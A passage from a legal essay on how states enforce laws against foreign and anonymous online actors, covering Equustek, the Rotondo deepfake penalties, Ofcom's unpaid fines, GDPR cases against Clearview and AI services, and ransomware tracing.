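The Supreme Court of Canada upheld such an order in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Equustek, a small company in British Columbia, made devices that let industrial machines exchange data. Its distributor, Datalink, relabelled the devices as its own and later used Equustek's secrets to make a competing product. When Canadian judges ordered Datalink to stop, it left the province and kept selling through websites from an unknown location. Google removed 345 Datalink pages from its Canadian search results, but Datalink moved the content to new addresses, and buyers abroad could still find it. A judge then ordered Google to stop listing Datalink's sites anywhere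 in the world.

Google argued that a Canadian judge could not control what people in other countries found, and that the order might break foreign law. Canada's Supreme Court, by seven votes to two, called this concern theoretical. Justice Abella reasoned that an order limited to Canada would not work, since most of the sales were abroad, and that few countries would object to suppressing the sale of stolen designs. If Google had evidence that obeying would break another country's law, it could ask the Canadian court to change the order.

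Google went to California instead, where a federal judge held that Section 230 made the Canadian order unenforceable in the United States. Equustek did not appear in the case. Google took the ruling back to British Columbia, where the judge declined in 2018 to alter the order. The American ruling allowed Google to list the pages but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. *Hartford Fire* rests on the same reasoning, under which a protective ruling at home may do little to help a company with business in both countries.

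The Court of Justice of the European Union was more cautious in *Google v. CNIL* (2019). The French data-protection authority, the CNIL, had fined Google €100,000 for refusing to apply the "right to be forgotten" worldwide. This right lets people have some search results about themselves removed. The judges noted that many countries do not recognise it, or balance privacy differently against the public's access to information. They found that European law required Google to remove results from its versions for all the member states, and to take measures to discourage people in the Union from getting round the removal, but not to remove results from every version in the world. However, a national authority may still order worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

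In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a live-streamed church service in Sydney. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, ordered X to remove the footage from 65 web addresses. X hid the posts from people in Australia, but Australians could still see them by using software that made them appear to be elsewhere. The Commissioner argued before an Australian judge that the statute's requirement to take "all reasonable steps" meant X had to remove the posts for everyone.

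In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett refused to extend a temporary order requiring X to hide posts from users worldwide. He reasoned that the Commissioner's reading of the law would let an Australian official decide what people worldwide saw on social media, including material with no connection to Australia. He thought the consequences for "orderly and amicable relations between nations" were obvious, and he expected other countries to ignore the notice. Since Parliament had not clearly intended this, he held that the "reasonable" steps the law required did not include worldwide removal. The Commissioner dropped the case the following month.

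These results can be reconciled because nearly every country protects trade secrets, while countries disagree about search results and footage of violence. A worldwide order intrudes less on other countries when they would condemn the material themselves, and in this respect sexual deepfakes are becoming more like Equustek's stolen designs. The woman in Sydney also has a local precedent. In *X v Twitter* (2017), an unknown person was leaking a company's confidential information on Twitter, and the Supreme Court of New South Wales ordered Twitter to remove the posts worldwide and disclose what it knew about the poster. But Twitter did not appear, so the judge heard no argument from the other side.

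### Which state can complain about an unknown operator?

In each of these disputes, the company that objected had a known home state. The home state of the person in Case B is unknown, so a judge in Sydney might reasonably ask which state's interests Australia would disregard by applying its law to him.

The simplest answer is that reaching an operator abroad disregards no other state's law until some government comes forward. *Hartford Fire* supports this view because the London reinsurers had to identify the British law that conflicted with the American one. An anonymous operator who stays away identifies no such conflict, and, as with passive personality, there is no decision by his own state for Australia to override. When he is found, he or his government can raise a conflict, and the court can reconsider.

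But a state can have an interest before anyone knows which state it is. If the operator is a satirist in Lisbon, Portugal has an interest in what people in Lisbon may say, whether or not the minister's government has traced the video there. Waiting for an objection also favours the investigating state, because people who have hidden from a foreign government have good reason not to come forward. Investigators may have published the satirist's name by the time Portugal learns of the case.

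A judge who doesn't know where the operator is can deal with part of this by considering the states where he might plausibly be. If almost all of them punish the act, it hardly matters which one he is in. Stealing credentials to break into an image model is a crime in most countries, and so is using a fake banker to take people's money. The operator's state probably has little interest in protecting that conduct, although it may still want to prosecute him itself. With a satirical deepfake, the plausible states would include many that protect it. The judge should then assume that a real conflict may exist and refuse to unmask the operator, or at least require much stronger reasons for doing so.

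Sexual deepfakes of adults are somewhere between these examples, since a number of countries have no specific law against them. But a country without such a law has not necessarily chosen to protect the conduct, as its parliament may not have addressed the issue yet. The absence of a law is therefore much weaker evidence of a conflict than a constitutional guarantee of free speech.

Orders to intermediaries affect a known state even when the operator's home is unknown. Svantesson describes intermediaries as easy targets for people who cannot identify whoever posted the material. When Australia orders an American host to delete the pictures or an American AI company to disclose its logs, it affects the United States, whose laws are known. The United States can object without knowing where the operator is, and it can respond through its courts, through Congress or through the agreement between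 the two countries that lets Australia send some orders directly.

The comity objection therefore applies better to orders against intermediaries than to applying Australian law to the operator. In Case A the host and the AI company may both be American, and the United States would have little reason to object to an order about sexual images that its own law forbids. In Case B there is no AI company, so the host may be the only intermediary. If it is in a country that neither punishes sexual deepfakes nor cares about them, an Australian order would probably have no effect, though it would be unlikely to cause offence.

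### Ranking the claims in Case A

Svantesson's *A New Jurisprudential Framework for Jurisdiction* (2015) proposes replacing territory with three requirements for choosing among competing states. Under his proposal, a state may exercise jurisdiction only if it has a substantial connection to the matter, it has a legitimate interest in the matter, and exercising jurisdiction is reasonable once that interest is balanced against others, including those of other states and the people affected.

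The framework does not give one state the whole of Case A. The break-in and the pictures are different wrongs, and the connections to them differ:

| State and claim | Connection | Interest | Main consideration against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, over the pictures | The victim lives there and suffered the harm there | Protecting a resident from sexual abuse | The operator's unknown home may have a claim too |
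| United States, over the break-in | The provider and its servers are there | Protecting the company and its customers | Few, since most states punish such break-ins |
| United States, over the pictures | The model made them in Virginia | Small, if no American appears in them | Australia's interest is much greater |
| Operator's home state, over both | He acted there | Strong in principle, but nobody can say what it is | It cannot act or object until someone identifies it |

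Australia should lead on the pictures and the United States on the break-in. This division is more precise than asking which country has the best claim to the whole case, and it keeps American prosecutors from gaining control over a wrong felt in Sydney because the server was in Virginia. Both governments would need the logs and could share them.

Svantesson has since argued for "market sovereignty", under which a state may claim jurisdiction over online conduct if it can effectively shut that conduct out of its market. This fits Ofcom's case quite well, because Britain can block 4chan, and Ofcom pointed out that the site promotes the size of its British audience to advertisers. It also fits the AI company in Case A if the company sells to Australians, but not the operator, who sells nothing in Australia and can make another picture after a block.

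Breyer's criticism of case-by-case balancing also applies to Svantesson's three requirements. Judges can disagree about what is "substantial" or "legitimate", and they may give their own state's interest more weight than a foreign state's. As with Lubin's centre-of-gravity test for searches, this bias would be worst when the operator is hidden.

One safeguard is for a state to take stronger measures only as it learns more. In Case A, Australia could ask the AI company to preserve its logs on the first day, since a mistaken request would do almost no harm. Disclosing the operator's name is irreversible, so it should require stronger evidence, and the judge should first consider whether the law of any state where he might plausibly live would protect what he did. Australia should decide whether to seek his extradition only after it knows where he is.

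Suppose the logs then lead to the flat in Manila. The Philippines now has a substantial connection, and its prosecutors can now explain its interest. If they are ready to charge him for the break-in and the pictures, Australia and the United States have a good reason to send their evidence there and wait. If they decline because Philippine law does not cover the pictures, Australia's claim is as strong as before. But the Philippines might then refuse to extradite him, since extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries.

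## What has online-harms enforcement abroad achieved?

Australia has pursued a man who posted sexual deepfakes of Australians while living in the Philippines. He ignored Australian law for months while abroad, and began to comply a week after police arrested him in Queensland.

### Anthony Rotondo's holiday

Between November 2022 and May 2023, Anthony Rotondo posted twelve fake moving images of six public figures, all living in Australia, to a website that specialises in deepfakes. None of them had consented. He found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a web page that produced nude or partly nude versions, and saved the result. *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025) sets out these facts. Justice Longbottom of the Federal Court of Australia left out the website's name to avoid advertising it.

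On 5 May 2023, when six of the images were online, the eSafety Commissioner emailed Rotondo a notice to remove the ones of two people and a direction to delete his copies. He replied that evening that he was not a resident of Australia and that the notice "means nothing to me", and invited her to get an arrest warrant. Over the next three weeks he posted six more images, some in retaliation against people involved in the notice. He also ignored two penalties of about A$3,300 each. While he was in the Philippines, the notice did not get any images removed and probably made things worse.

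Rotondo landed in Brisbane for a holiday on 10 October 2023. The Australian Federal Police told the eSafety Commissioner, who sued him nine days after he arrived, according to Justice Derrington's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 3)* (2023). A judge ordered him to take the images down and keep the names of the people in them confidential. He responded by emailing the confidential papers, with deepfakes of other people, to the Commissioner and 49 other addresses, some of which appeared to belong to news organisations.

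Queensland police arrested him the next day on unrelated charges. From early November, while in custody, he gave the Commissioner's staff his passwords and they removed the images. The first two had been online for almost a year.

The court fined Rotondo A$25,000 for contempt in December 2023. In September 2025 Justice Longbottom ordered him to pay a further A$343,500, in what the Commissioner called the first civil penalty case under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021. She set A$35,000 for each image he posted after the notice, against A$15,000 for most of the earlier ones, because by then he was deliberately defying the law. The maximum was more than A$54 million, mainly because each day he ignored the notice and the direction counted as a separate breach. Rotondo told her he had no money but offered no evidence. She accepted that he was not well resourced, so Australia may collect little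 of the penalty.

Longbottom also meant the penalty to deter other people. Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, gave evidence that people may be deterred if they know that this kind of abuse is unlawful and that punishment is likely. Someone in Australia who reads the judgment has reason to believe both, but someone abroad might conclude only that they should avoid travelling there.

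### The link in section 75

Section 75 of the Online Safety Act forbids posting an intimate image, real or fake, without the consent of the person it shows. It applies if either the poster or the person in the image is "ordinarily resident in Australia". Rotondo seems to have been living in the Philippines, so his liability depended on the residence of the people he depicted.

This is close to the effects doctrine, but it uses the victim's home instead of the place of the harm. It is easier to apply because a court does not have to decide where a humiliation happened or how substantial it was. The section also does not require the poster to have aimed at Australia or known that the victim lived there, so the woman in Sydney would not need a caption naming her school.

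A residence test also gives different results from a nationality test. Section 75 covers a New Zealander living in Sydney but probably not an Australian who has moved abroad for good, unless the person who posted the image lives in Australia. Protection for the Australian working in a country where the police take no interest in deepfakes would therefore depend on whether a court still considered Australia her home.

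The Act also exempts a website if nobody in Australia can reach any of its material. Section 75 might therefore not apply to users of a site that blocked all visitors from Australia, even though people elsewhere could still see the pictures.

Parliament expected some posters to be anonymous, so a complainant who cannot identify the person responsible need only say so in her complaint to the Commissioner. The woman in Sydney could therefore complain on the first day in both Case A and Case B. The Commissioner cannot send a notice to a person she has not found, but the Act also lets her send one to the website or its hosting company.

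Rotondo had no lawyer and admitted the breaches, so his case does not show how the section would hold up against a determined defence. He argued that the images were not defamatory, which Longbottom held to be irrelevant, but nobody seems to have argued that Australia had no right to regulate a man in the Philippines.

### If he had stayed away

Section 75 would have covered Rotondo's acts even if he had never taken the holiday. The Commissioner could probably have sued him, served him by email with a judge's permission and won a default judgment. She would then have had to collect the penalty abroad, where the courts might well refuse to enforce it. She could not have had him extradited for breaching section 75, because the section imposes a civil penalty and extradition is for crimes.

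Justice Longbottom accepted that removal of the images was "unlikely to have ever occurred" without the respondent's cooperation, which he gave only in custody. He had defied the court's order for several days after his arrival in Australia became known, so his presence alone was not enough. The Commissioner's more generous explanation, which Justice Derrington accepted, was that he cooperated as soon as he reasonably could after learning of the contempt application. Whether custody or the contempt charge led him to cooperate, Australia could use either only because he was in the country.

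An anonymous poster would have been even safer from enforcement than Rotondo. By May 2023 investigators had traced the images to him and had an email address that he answered. He sent them a link to four of his own pictures while asking whether they had the right person. The police could tell the Commissioner when he arrived because they had his name, but an unidentified poster could have spent the same fortnight on the Gold Coast unnoticed.

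### Britain's unpaid fines

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is aimed mostly at companies. Under the Act, Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's enforcement record is a better test of effects-based regulation than one man's case, because it involves several foreign providers that reacted in different ways.

Ofcom's online-safety director, Oliver Griffiths (2026), told a House of Lords committee in a letter headed *Online Safety Act* that by 6 October 2026 the regulator had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2 per cent of the amount imposed. A political blog quoted by Tsai, citing Dawes's evidence to MPs two weeks later, reported that two of eleven fines had been paid, but it probably confused fines with providers. It also reported that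 four of the sites had blocked British visitors and that three were carrying on unchanged.

One of the two that paid was Itai Tech Ltd, which ran a website for making fake nudes and owed £55,000. The other was probably First Time Videos LLC, a pornography company that Ofcom fined £80,000 in June 2026, since the two amounts add up to exactly £135,000. Both fines were small, and both companies seem to have paid without Ofcom seizing anything. Itai Tech may not be foreign, because British company names usually end in "Ltd". There is therefore very little evidence that Ofcom can collect from an unwilling company abroad.

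Companies based abroad, or with no declared base, owe most of the money Ofcom has imposed in fines. Ofcom fined nine such companies a total of £6.1 million between April 2025 and June 2026, according to its reply to a *Freedom of Information request* (2026). It refused to reveal how much they had paid, because the law restricts what it can disclose about individual businesses.

When a company has property in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs. Otherwise, as Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains, it may need help from foreign police and private investigators to find someone to pursue and assets to seize. It may then need a foreign court to recognise the British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that ask for little information about their owners, so the people behind a public website with millions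 of visitors can be almost as well hidden as the operator in Case B.

Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, since they tend to have British assets. So far Ofcom has concentrated on small services that it considers especially dangerous, and the great majority of those are abroad. The payment rate therefore partly reflects which companies Ofcom chose first.

### Leaving without paying

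Payment is a poor guide to whether a service changed its behaviour, as these five cases show:

| Service | Total fines | Paid by 6 October 2026? | What the provider did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itai Tech's "nudify" site | £55,000 | Yes | Blocked British visitors |
| Suicide forum, fined in May 2026 | £950,000 | No | Blocked most British visitors |
| Pornography site, fined in July 2026 | £630,000 | No | Blocked British visitors |
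| Pornography site, fined in September 2026 | £730,000 | No | Added age checks, then blocked British visitors |
| 4chan | £546,000 | No | Refused to comply |

The July and September figures come from Ofcom's announcements in 2026. Four of the five services changed what they offered in Britain, though only one paid. These cases are ones that Ofcom chose to publicise or that became famous, so they don't show how often enforcement succeeds.

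Most of the services withdrew from Britain by "geoblocking", or refusing connections from British network addresses. Ofcom accepts this as an alternative to the safety measures that the Act requires. The best evidence that pressure from abroad caused the withdrawal comes from the suicide forum, which has a provider in the United States and is reportedly linked to more than 130 deaths in the United Kingdom. The forum had blocked British visitors before, but people with accounts could still log in. In May 2026, Ofcom fined the provider and announced that it was preparing to ask a court to block the site. The forum then blocked these logins, according to Ofcom's update of July 2026. It seems unlikely that it would have done so without the threat.

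Users in Britain can still get around a geoblock, as Australians did to see posts X had hidden, and a provider can remove the block at any time. Ofcom monitors the sites that have withdrawn and had a watchlist of them by October 2025. That month, it reported 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025).

Withdrawal has little effect on other countries, which is one reason their governments have little to object to. But it also leaves the harmful material online for the rest of the world. Ofcom found nothing more it could require of the forum without affecting users in other countries, and the Act does not let it regulate worldwide use. If a site hosting the pictures of the woman in Sydney blocked Australians, her neighbours could not easily find the pictures, but her relatives in New Zealand still could.

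A change at one site may also make little difference to what people see overall. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Baroness Keeley, the chair, cites an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the duties to protect them took effect. That finding covers British as well as foreign services, so it cannot show how well Ofcom regulates companies abroad, but it does make the number of blocked sites less impressive.

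### Orders to payment firms and internet providers

When a provider abroad keeps breaking the rules, Ofcom can ask a British court for what it calls business disruption measures. Ofcom's *Investigation into an online suicide discussion forum* describes two kinds of order against third parties. One requires third parties, which can include payment and advertising companies, to withdraw their services from the site. The other requires them to block access to the site and is useful mainly against internet providers. Neither order depends on finding the site's owner or getting help from a foreign court, so both suit a regulator that knows little more than the site's web address.

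Ofcom can seek a court order only while a breach continues. Once the suicide forum had blocked most British visitors, Ofcom no longer had grounds to go to court, although £950,000 remained unpaid. It considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum removed its block, but found that the Act provided no way to get one. A provider can therefore break the rules for months, then block British visitors when an order seems close, without paying.

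Griffiths suggested several changes to the House of Lords committee:

- Ofcom could get an order in advance against a site that has withdrawn but might return.
- Failure to pay a fine could be enough for an order.
- A court could make a temporary order when Ofcom suspects a breach and the risk is serious, without the nearly complete case it needs now.
- An order could extend to copies of a site at new addresses without another hearing.
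- Ofcom could itself require urgent action from a provider for a limited time.

The second suggestion would be less effective than it seems against a site that has already left Britain, because a company with no British income isn't hurt when British payment firms drop it. It would matter to companies that want to come back. The fourth suggestion would be more useful, since someone who loses a web address can register another in minutes.

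Intermediaries sometimes act without an order. Major search engines removed their links to the forum after Ofcom's investigation. Ofcom also wrote to British internet providers to confirm that its net neutrality rules allowed them to filter suicide material. These steps made the forum harder to find, whatever its owner decided.

### The sellers of "nudify" tools

The Itai Tech case is the closest of these to AI misuse. The company provides AI tools that alter photographs to make people seem undressed (BBC News, *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks*). Ofcom opened its case in May 2025. The company answered a formal demand for information only after Ofcom had provisionally found against it in September. By January 2026 it had paid its fine and blocked British visitors, and Ofcom closed the case (Ofcom, *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*, 2025).

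This is less of a success than it looks. £50,000 of the fine was for failing to keep children away from pornography, and the rest was for the late answer. The duty that Ofcom enforced protects young visitors to the site, not the women in the pictures. The block makes the tool harder to use in the UK, but a man in Madrid can still use it on a photograph of a woman in Manchester.

In New Jersey, a lawsuit over the AI tool ClothOff names a company in the British Virgin Islands whose alleged operators are in Belarus, and delivering the court papers has been difficult. Even if a judge allows the papers to be sent by email, the plaintiff's best hope is probably an order against the companies that keep ClothOff online.

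In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney brought a single lawsuit over 16 of the most visited "nudify" websites. A defendant with an American bank account has a reason to settle, while one that never appears in court may lose by default and pay nothing. The owner of a site that goes offline may have given up or moved it to another address, so the number of closed sites is an uncertain measure of how many people can still make fake nude images.

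A large company is much easier to deal with. Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs that X had changed in response to the regulator, according to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He also said, of "nudification" by Grok, the AI model built into X, that Ofcom had not known what Grok had done until the regulator investigated. Ofcom could at least question X, which has an address, staff and a business to protect.

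Even the ClothOff defendants are easier targets than the operator in Case A or Case B. Someone selling a tool needs a web address that customers can find and usually a way for them to pay, either of which can lead investigators to an intermediary, but someone who makes pictures out of spite needs neither. Rotondo is the only individual user in these cases whom a regulator pursued to a penalty, and he answered its emails from an account it had already connected to him.

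Closing a tool can also make its users harder to find. If the operator in Case A had used a nudify site instead of stolen credentials for an American company's model, the site might hold the photograph he uploaded, his network address and a payment record. Those records may disappear if a regulator frightens the owner into shutting the site down overnight. The woman in Sydney would want the regulator to secure them first, but an owner hiding in another country has little reason to allow that.

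In Case B the operator has the model on his own computer, so he could keep making pictures even if every nudify service shut down. The Commissioner could send a notice to the website where he posts them and to its hosting company, but Rotondo's images stayed up until he handed over his passwords.

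## What has data-protection enforcement abroad achieved?

Privacy regulators have pursued foreign companies for longer than online-safety regulators have, and have imposed much larger fines. In Europe they rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in May 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving. The GDPR governs the "processing" of personal data, which means almost anything done with information about an identifiable person. Making a fake picture of a real woman qualifies, and so does posting it under her name. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data, including an individual acting alone.

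### When a foreigner comes under the GDPR

Article 3 covers processing connected with a controller's establishment in the Union, such as a branch office, even if the computers are elsewhere. It also covers processing by a controller with no establishment there if the processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union or monitoring their behaviour there.

The GDPR's introductory recitals list signs that a company is offering goods or services to people in Europe or monitoring them. A website is not an offer just because Europeans can open it, but taking orders in a European language or currency may show that the company has customers there in mind. Monitoring includes tracking people online, particularly to build profiles of them. The Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025), the main British judgment on Article 3, reproduces guidance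 from the European Data Protection Board, which is made up of the national regulators. The Board thinks that monitoring implies a purpose, so not every collection of data about Europeans counts.

These conditions turn the effects doctrine into a test that a regulator can check. In *Google v. CNIL*, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that search results about a person whose interests are centred in the Union are likely to have "immediate and substantial effects" on that person, which is close to the qualified effects test in *Intel*. Under Article 3, a regulator does not have to measure those effects and can look instead for, for example, a price list in euros or a tracking cookie. The person affected only has to be in the Union at the time, whatever their nationality or residence, so a company that tracks an Australian tourist around Paris is subject to the law.

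The disadvantage of data-protection law is that harm alone is not enough for it to apply to a foreign defendant. In *Soriano v Forensic News* (2021), a man living in Britain sued an American website and its journalists over articles about him. Lord Justice Warby, in the English Court of Appeal, thought it artificial to call publication itself a form of monitoring, but found it arguable that someone who collects information online about a person's behaviour in Europe, analyses it and publishes the result is monitoring that person.

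Suppose the woman in Case B lives in Lyon instead of Sydney. If the operator is in Hanoi and used one photograph of her, the GDPR may not cover him, because he has not offered her goods or services and probably has not monitored her behaviour. If he is in Lisbon, it probably does, because he is established in the Union. Whether the GDPR applies therefore depends on his location, which is unknown. The fraudster who sends out an AI agent to search public profiles for likely victims is easier to bring under the GDPR wherever he is, because his agent is building profiles of them.

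### The duty to appoint a representative

A foreign controller that is subject to the GDPR because it offers goods or services to people in the EU, or monitors their behaviour there, must appoint a representative in one of the member states where those people are. Article 27 exempts public bodies and occasional, low-risk processing. Regulators and members of the public can write to the representative as well as the company, or instead of it. If 4chan had had a representative in London, it would have had little reason to complain about service by email. But the representative does not normally have to pay the company's fines.

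The duty to appoint a representative in the EU works best on companies that intend to obey the law anyway. In 2021 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that publishes people's home addresses, €525,000 for not having a representative, but such a fine is no easier to collect than any other.

### Clearview in the British courts

Cases against Clearview AI, a Delaware company, have tested the monitoring condition most thoroughly. Its software copies pictures of faces from public web pages, with details such as the page's address and the name on a social media profile. It converts each face into a string of numbers and stores similar faces close together. By October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images and was growing by about 75 million a day. A police force uploads a photograph and gets back up to 120 similar faces, with links to where they appeared.

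In 2021 privacy groups complained about Clearview in five jurisdictions, as Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* recounts. On 18 May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the British data-protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800 and served an enforcement notice on it. Clearview had no office in Britain. British organisations had run 721 searches during a trial of Clearview's service that ended in March 2020, but by the time of the fine its clients were in the United States and countries such as Panama, Brazil and Mexico.

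Clearview appealed, and in October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal decided that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the tribunal largely agreed with the regulator. It accepted that Clearview's processing was "related to" monitoring by its clients, but those clients were foreign governments or worked for them, and the GDPR does not apply to what foreign governments do.

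On 6 October 2025 the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. Clearview had argued that it only gathered and indexed pictures, and that monitoring requires somebody to watch or analyse. The judges preferred the regulator's comparison with a hotel that films its lobby. The hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody plays the recording, because it made the recording so that someone could. The judges also rejected Clearview's point that it sorted the pictures by face and not by behaviour, because anyone who wants to follow a person's behaviour would sort the material by person.

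The Upper Tribunal also reached the same result by a separate route, holding that Article 3 covers a company whose processing is closely connected with monitoring by somebody else. Clearview's barrister conceded that the company would be in "grave difficulty" if Article 3's words had their ordinary meaning. She argued for a narrower meaning, partly because British courts presume that statutes do not extend abroad. The UK Supreme Court relied on that presumption in 2021 when it refused to let the Serious Fraud Office demand documents held abroad from an American company with no presence in Britain. The Upper Tribunal held that the presumption did not help Clearview because Article 3 expressly extends abroad.

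Clearview's argument from comity was more original. Everyone agreed that the Commissioner could not regulate foreign police. Clearview contended that regulating their supplier would have the same effect indirectly, because its search and the client's investigation merged when a detective uploaded a photograph. The judges saw two parties doing separate jobs one after the other, as in any electronic transaction. International law can protect a private company that acts as a state's agent or exercises its authority, but Clearview disclaimed both roles. Claiming either would have undercut its argument that it was independent of its clients and had no part in their monitoring.

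Enforcement could still affect foreign police, since a detective in Panama would get fewer matches if Clearview had to delete the faces it collected from Britain. But Clearview's barrister accepted that states could do their police work without the service, and comity has never entitled governments to use the contractor they prefer.

The Upper Tribunal sent the case back for a decision on the fine, but in December 2025 it gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case over three days from 19 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) relies on Privacy International's written argument to set out the three questions: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether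 serving foreign states takes it outside the law. If the judges answer yes to the first, the appeal fails. According to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026), Clearview maintains that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. No ruling seems to have followed by early December, and more than four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview has to pay it.

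### Fines on the continent

Regulators on the continent had less trouble with jurisdiction. Clifford Chance's *ICO v Clearview AI* lists authorities in France, the Netherlands, Italy, Austria and Hamburg that considered Clearview to be within the GDPR. The French, Italian, Greek and Dutch authorities also imposed fines:

| Authority | Announced | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | March 2022 | €20 million |
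| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring the first decision | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, and there is no sign that authorities have collected any of it. Privacy International wrote after the British ruling that the company had "rejected, ignored or evaded the fines issued" and was still expanding. When the Dutch authority announced its fine, Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable. It had not objected in time, so it could no longer appeal.

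Clearview has so far paid neither the British fine, which it contested, nor the Dutch one, which it ignored. Its barrister had reminded the Upper Tribunal of an old reason for reading statutes narrowly, that claiming authority over absent foreigners is usually futile as well as discourteous. This was a weak argument about what European legislators meant, but it has been accurate as a prediction of whether the fines would be paid.

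Illinois obtained more from Clearview than European regulators did, because its courts had power over an American company and no European regulator did. On 4 May 2022, two weeks before the British fine, Clearview settled a case there. It then blocked searches of photographs taken in the state and stopped analysing faces in images whose data pointed to Illinois, or that came from servers with Illinois network addresses or from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". Clearview could presumably apply similar limits to Britain, though imperfectly, since only about 2 per cent of its images carried data showing where they were taken.

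In October 2025 noyb, the Austrian campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime, and a prosecutor, unlike a privacy regulator, can seek an arrest. If the complaint led to charges, Clearview's executives would risk arrest when they travelled, as Anthony Rotondo did. This approach depends on knowing who runs the company.

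### Italy's orders against AI services

The Italian data-protection authority has had quicker results by ordering companies to stop handling Italians' data. In March 2023 it issued such an order to OpenAI, which withdrew ChatGPT from Italy and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy information and controls.

In January 2025 the Italian data-protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, what data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. The companies behind the chatbot answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but the website reportedly kept working for a while.

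Article 3 applies much more clearly to offering Italians an app than to collecting their photographs, and DeepSeek depended on two American companies to distribute its app. But DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download. Removing the app from the stores did not stop people in Italy from running a model on a home computer, where the authority could not see them using it.

In October 2025 the authority made a similar order against the company behind ClothOff, the nudify tool at issue in the New Jersey lawsuit. If the company or an internet provider acts on the order, it will help Italians more than a fine the company could ignore, but it won't remove pictures that customers have already saved.

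### A controller without a name

All these decisions were against parties a regulator could at least write to, since Clearview, DeepSeek and even Locatefamily.com had known names and websites. The operator in Case B is also a controller, if the GDPR covers him at all, but a regulator cannot serve a penalty notice on a person it cannot identify. The duty to appoint a representative does not solve this, because he is hiding from the people who would contact the representative.

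The GDPR also exempts what individuals do "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". The AI Act has a similar exclusion, which might protect someone who makes fake pictures out of spite, but European judges have read the data-protection exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had put details about her colleagues on her web page. The Court of Justice held that the equivalent exemption in the older law did not cover publication to an unlimited number of people online. An operator who posts a deepfake on an open website therefore loses the exemption, but one who makes pictures for himself and never shares them may keep it, and in Case B nobody else would know that they existed.

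A regulator who cannot find the operator can look for another controller. In December 2025 the Court of Justice decided *Russmedia*, a Romanian case in which an unidentified person had posted an advertisement falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The Court held that the company running the advertising site was also a controller, so the woman had a remedy although nobody had found the advertiser. Before publishing such an advertisement, the company had to check that the advertiser was the woman pictured or had her explicit consent.

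The Upper Tribunal decided that processing can come under Article 3 because it relates to monitoring by somebody else. On that reading, Article 3 might also cover the AI company in Case A, whose model an unknown fraudster uses to profile people in Lyon. The company's connection to the monitoring would be much looser than Clearview's, because Clearview built its database for clients who wanted to identify people, while the fraudster broke into a service built for other things. The Court of Appeal may narrow the Tribunal's reading.

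For the picture of a single woman, the website is the more promising target. If it has an office in the Union, her regulator can order it to remove the picture without knowing whether the person who made it used a hosted model or his own computer. If it is a forum like 4chan, whose assets are all in the United States, the regulator faces the same problem as the French, Greek and Dutch authorities do with Clearview.

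## What has ransomware enforcement achieved?

Police investigating ransomware usually don't know who the attackers are, whereas the European regulators that fined Clearview knew whom to write to. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand money for the key. Many gangs also copy the files and threaten to publish them, and some no longer lock them. The gangs hide their names, attack organisations in dozens of countries and rent servers from companies that ignore complaints, which makes them the closest precedent for the operator in Case B. But extortion is a crime almost everywhere, so a state that identifies a suspect can request extradition, which the eSafety Commissioner could not have done with Anthony Rotondo.

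### From a ransom note to an arrest

An investigation starts with what the attackers left with the victim, typically a ransom note, some messages, traces of the break-in and a payment address. The messages seldom reveal where the attackers are. FinCEN, a unit of the US Treasury, collects reports of suspicious payments from banks and other firms, and its *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025) analyses those that concern ransomware. About two thirds of the reports that mentioned how the attackers communicated mentioned Tor, the software that hid Playpen's visitors.

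The money is easier to follow because attackers took 97 per cent of the reported payments in bitcoin, whose public ledger shows every transfer between wallets, though not who owns the wallets. According to FinCEN, attackers usually collect ransoms in wallets that no company manages and then launder the money through exchanges. If an exchange has checked its customers' identities, investigators may get a suspect's name from it before they know which country the suspect is in.

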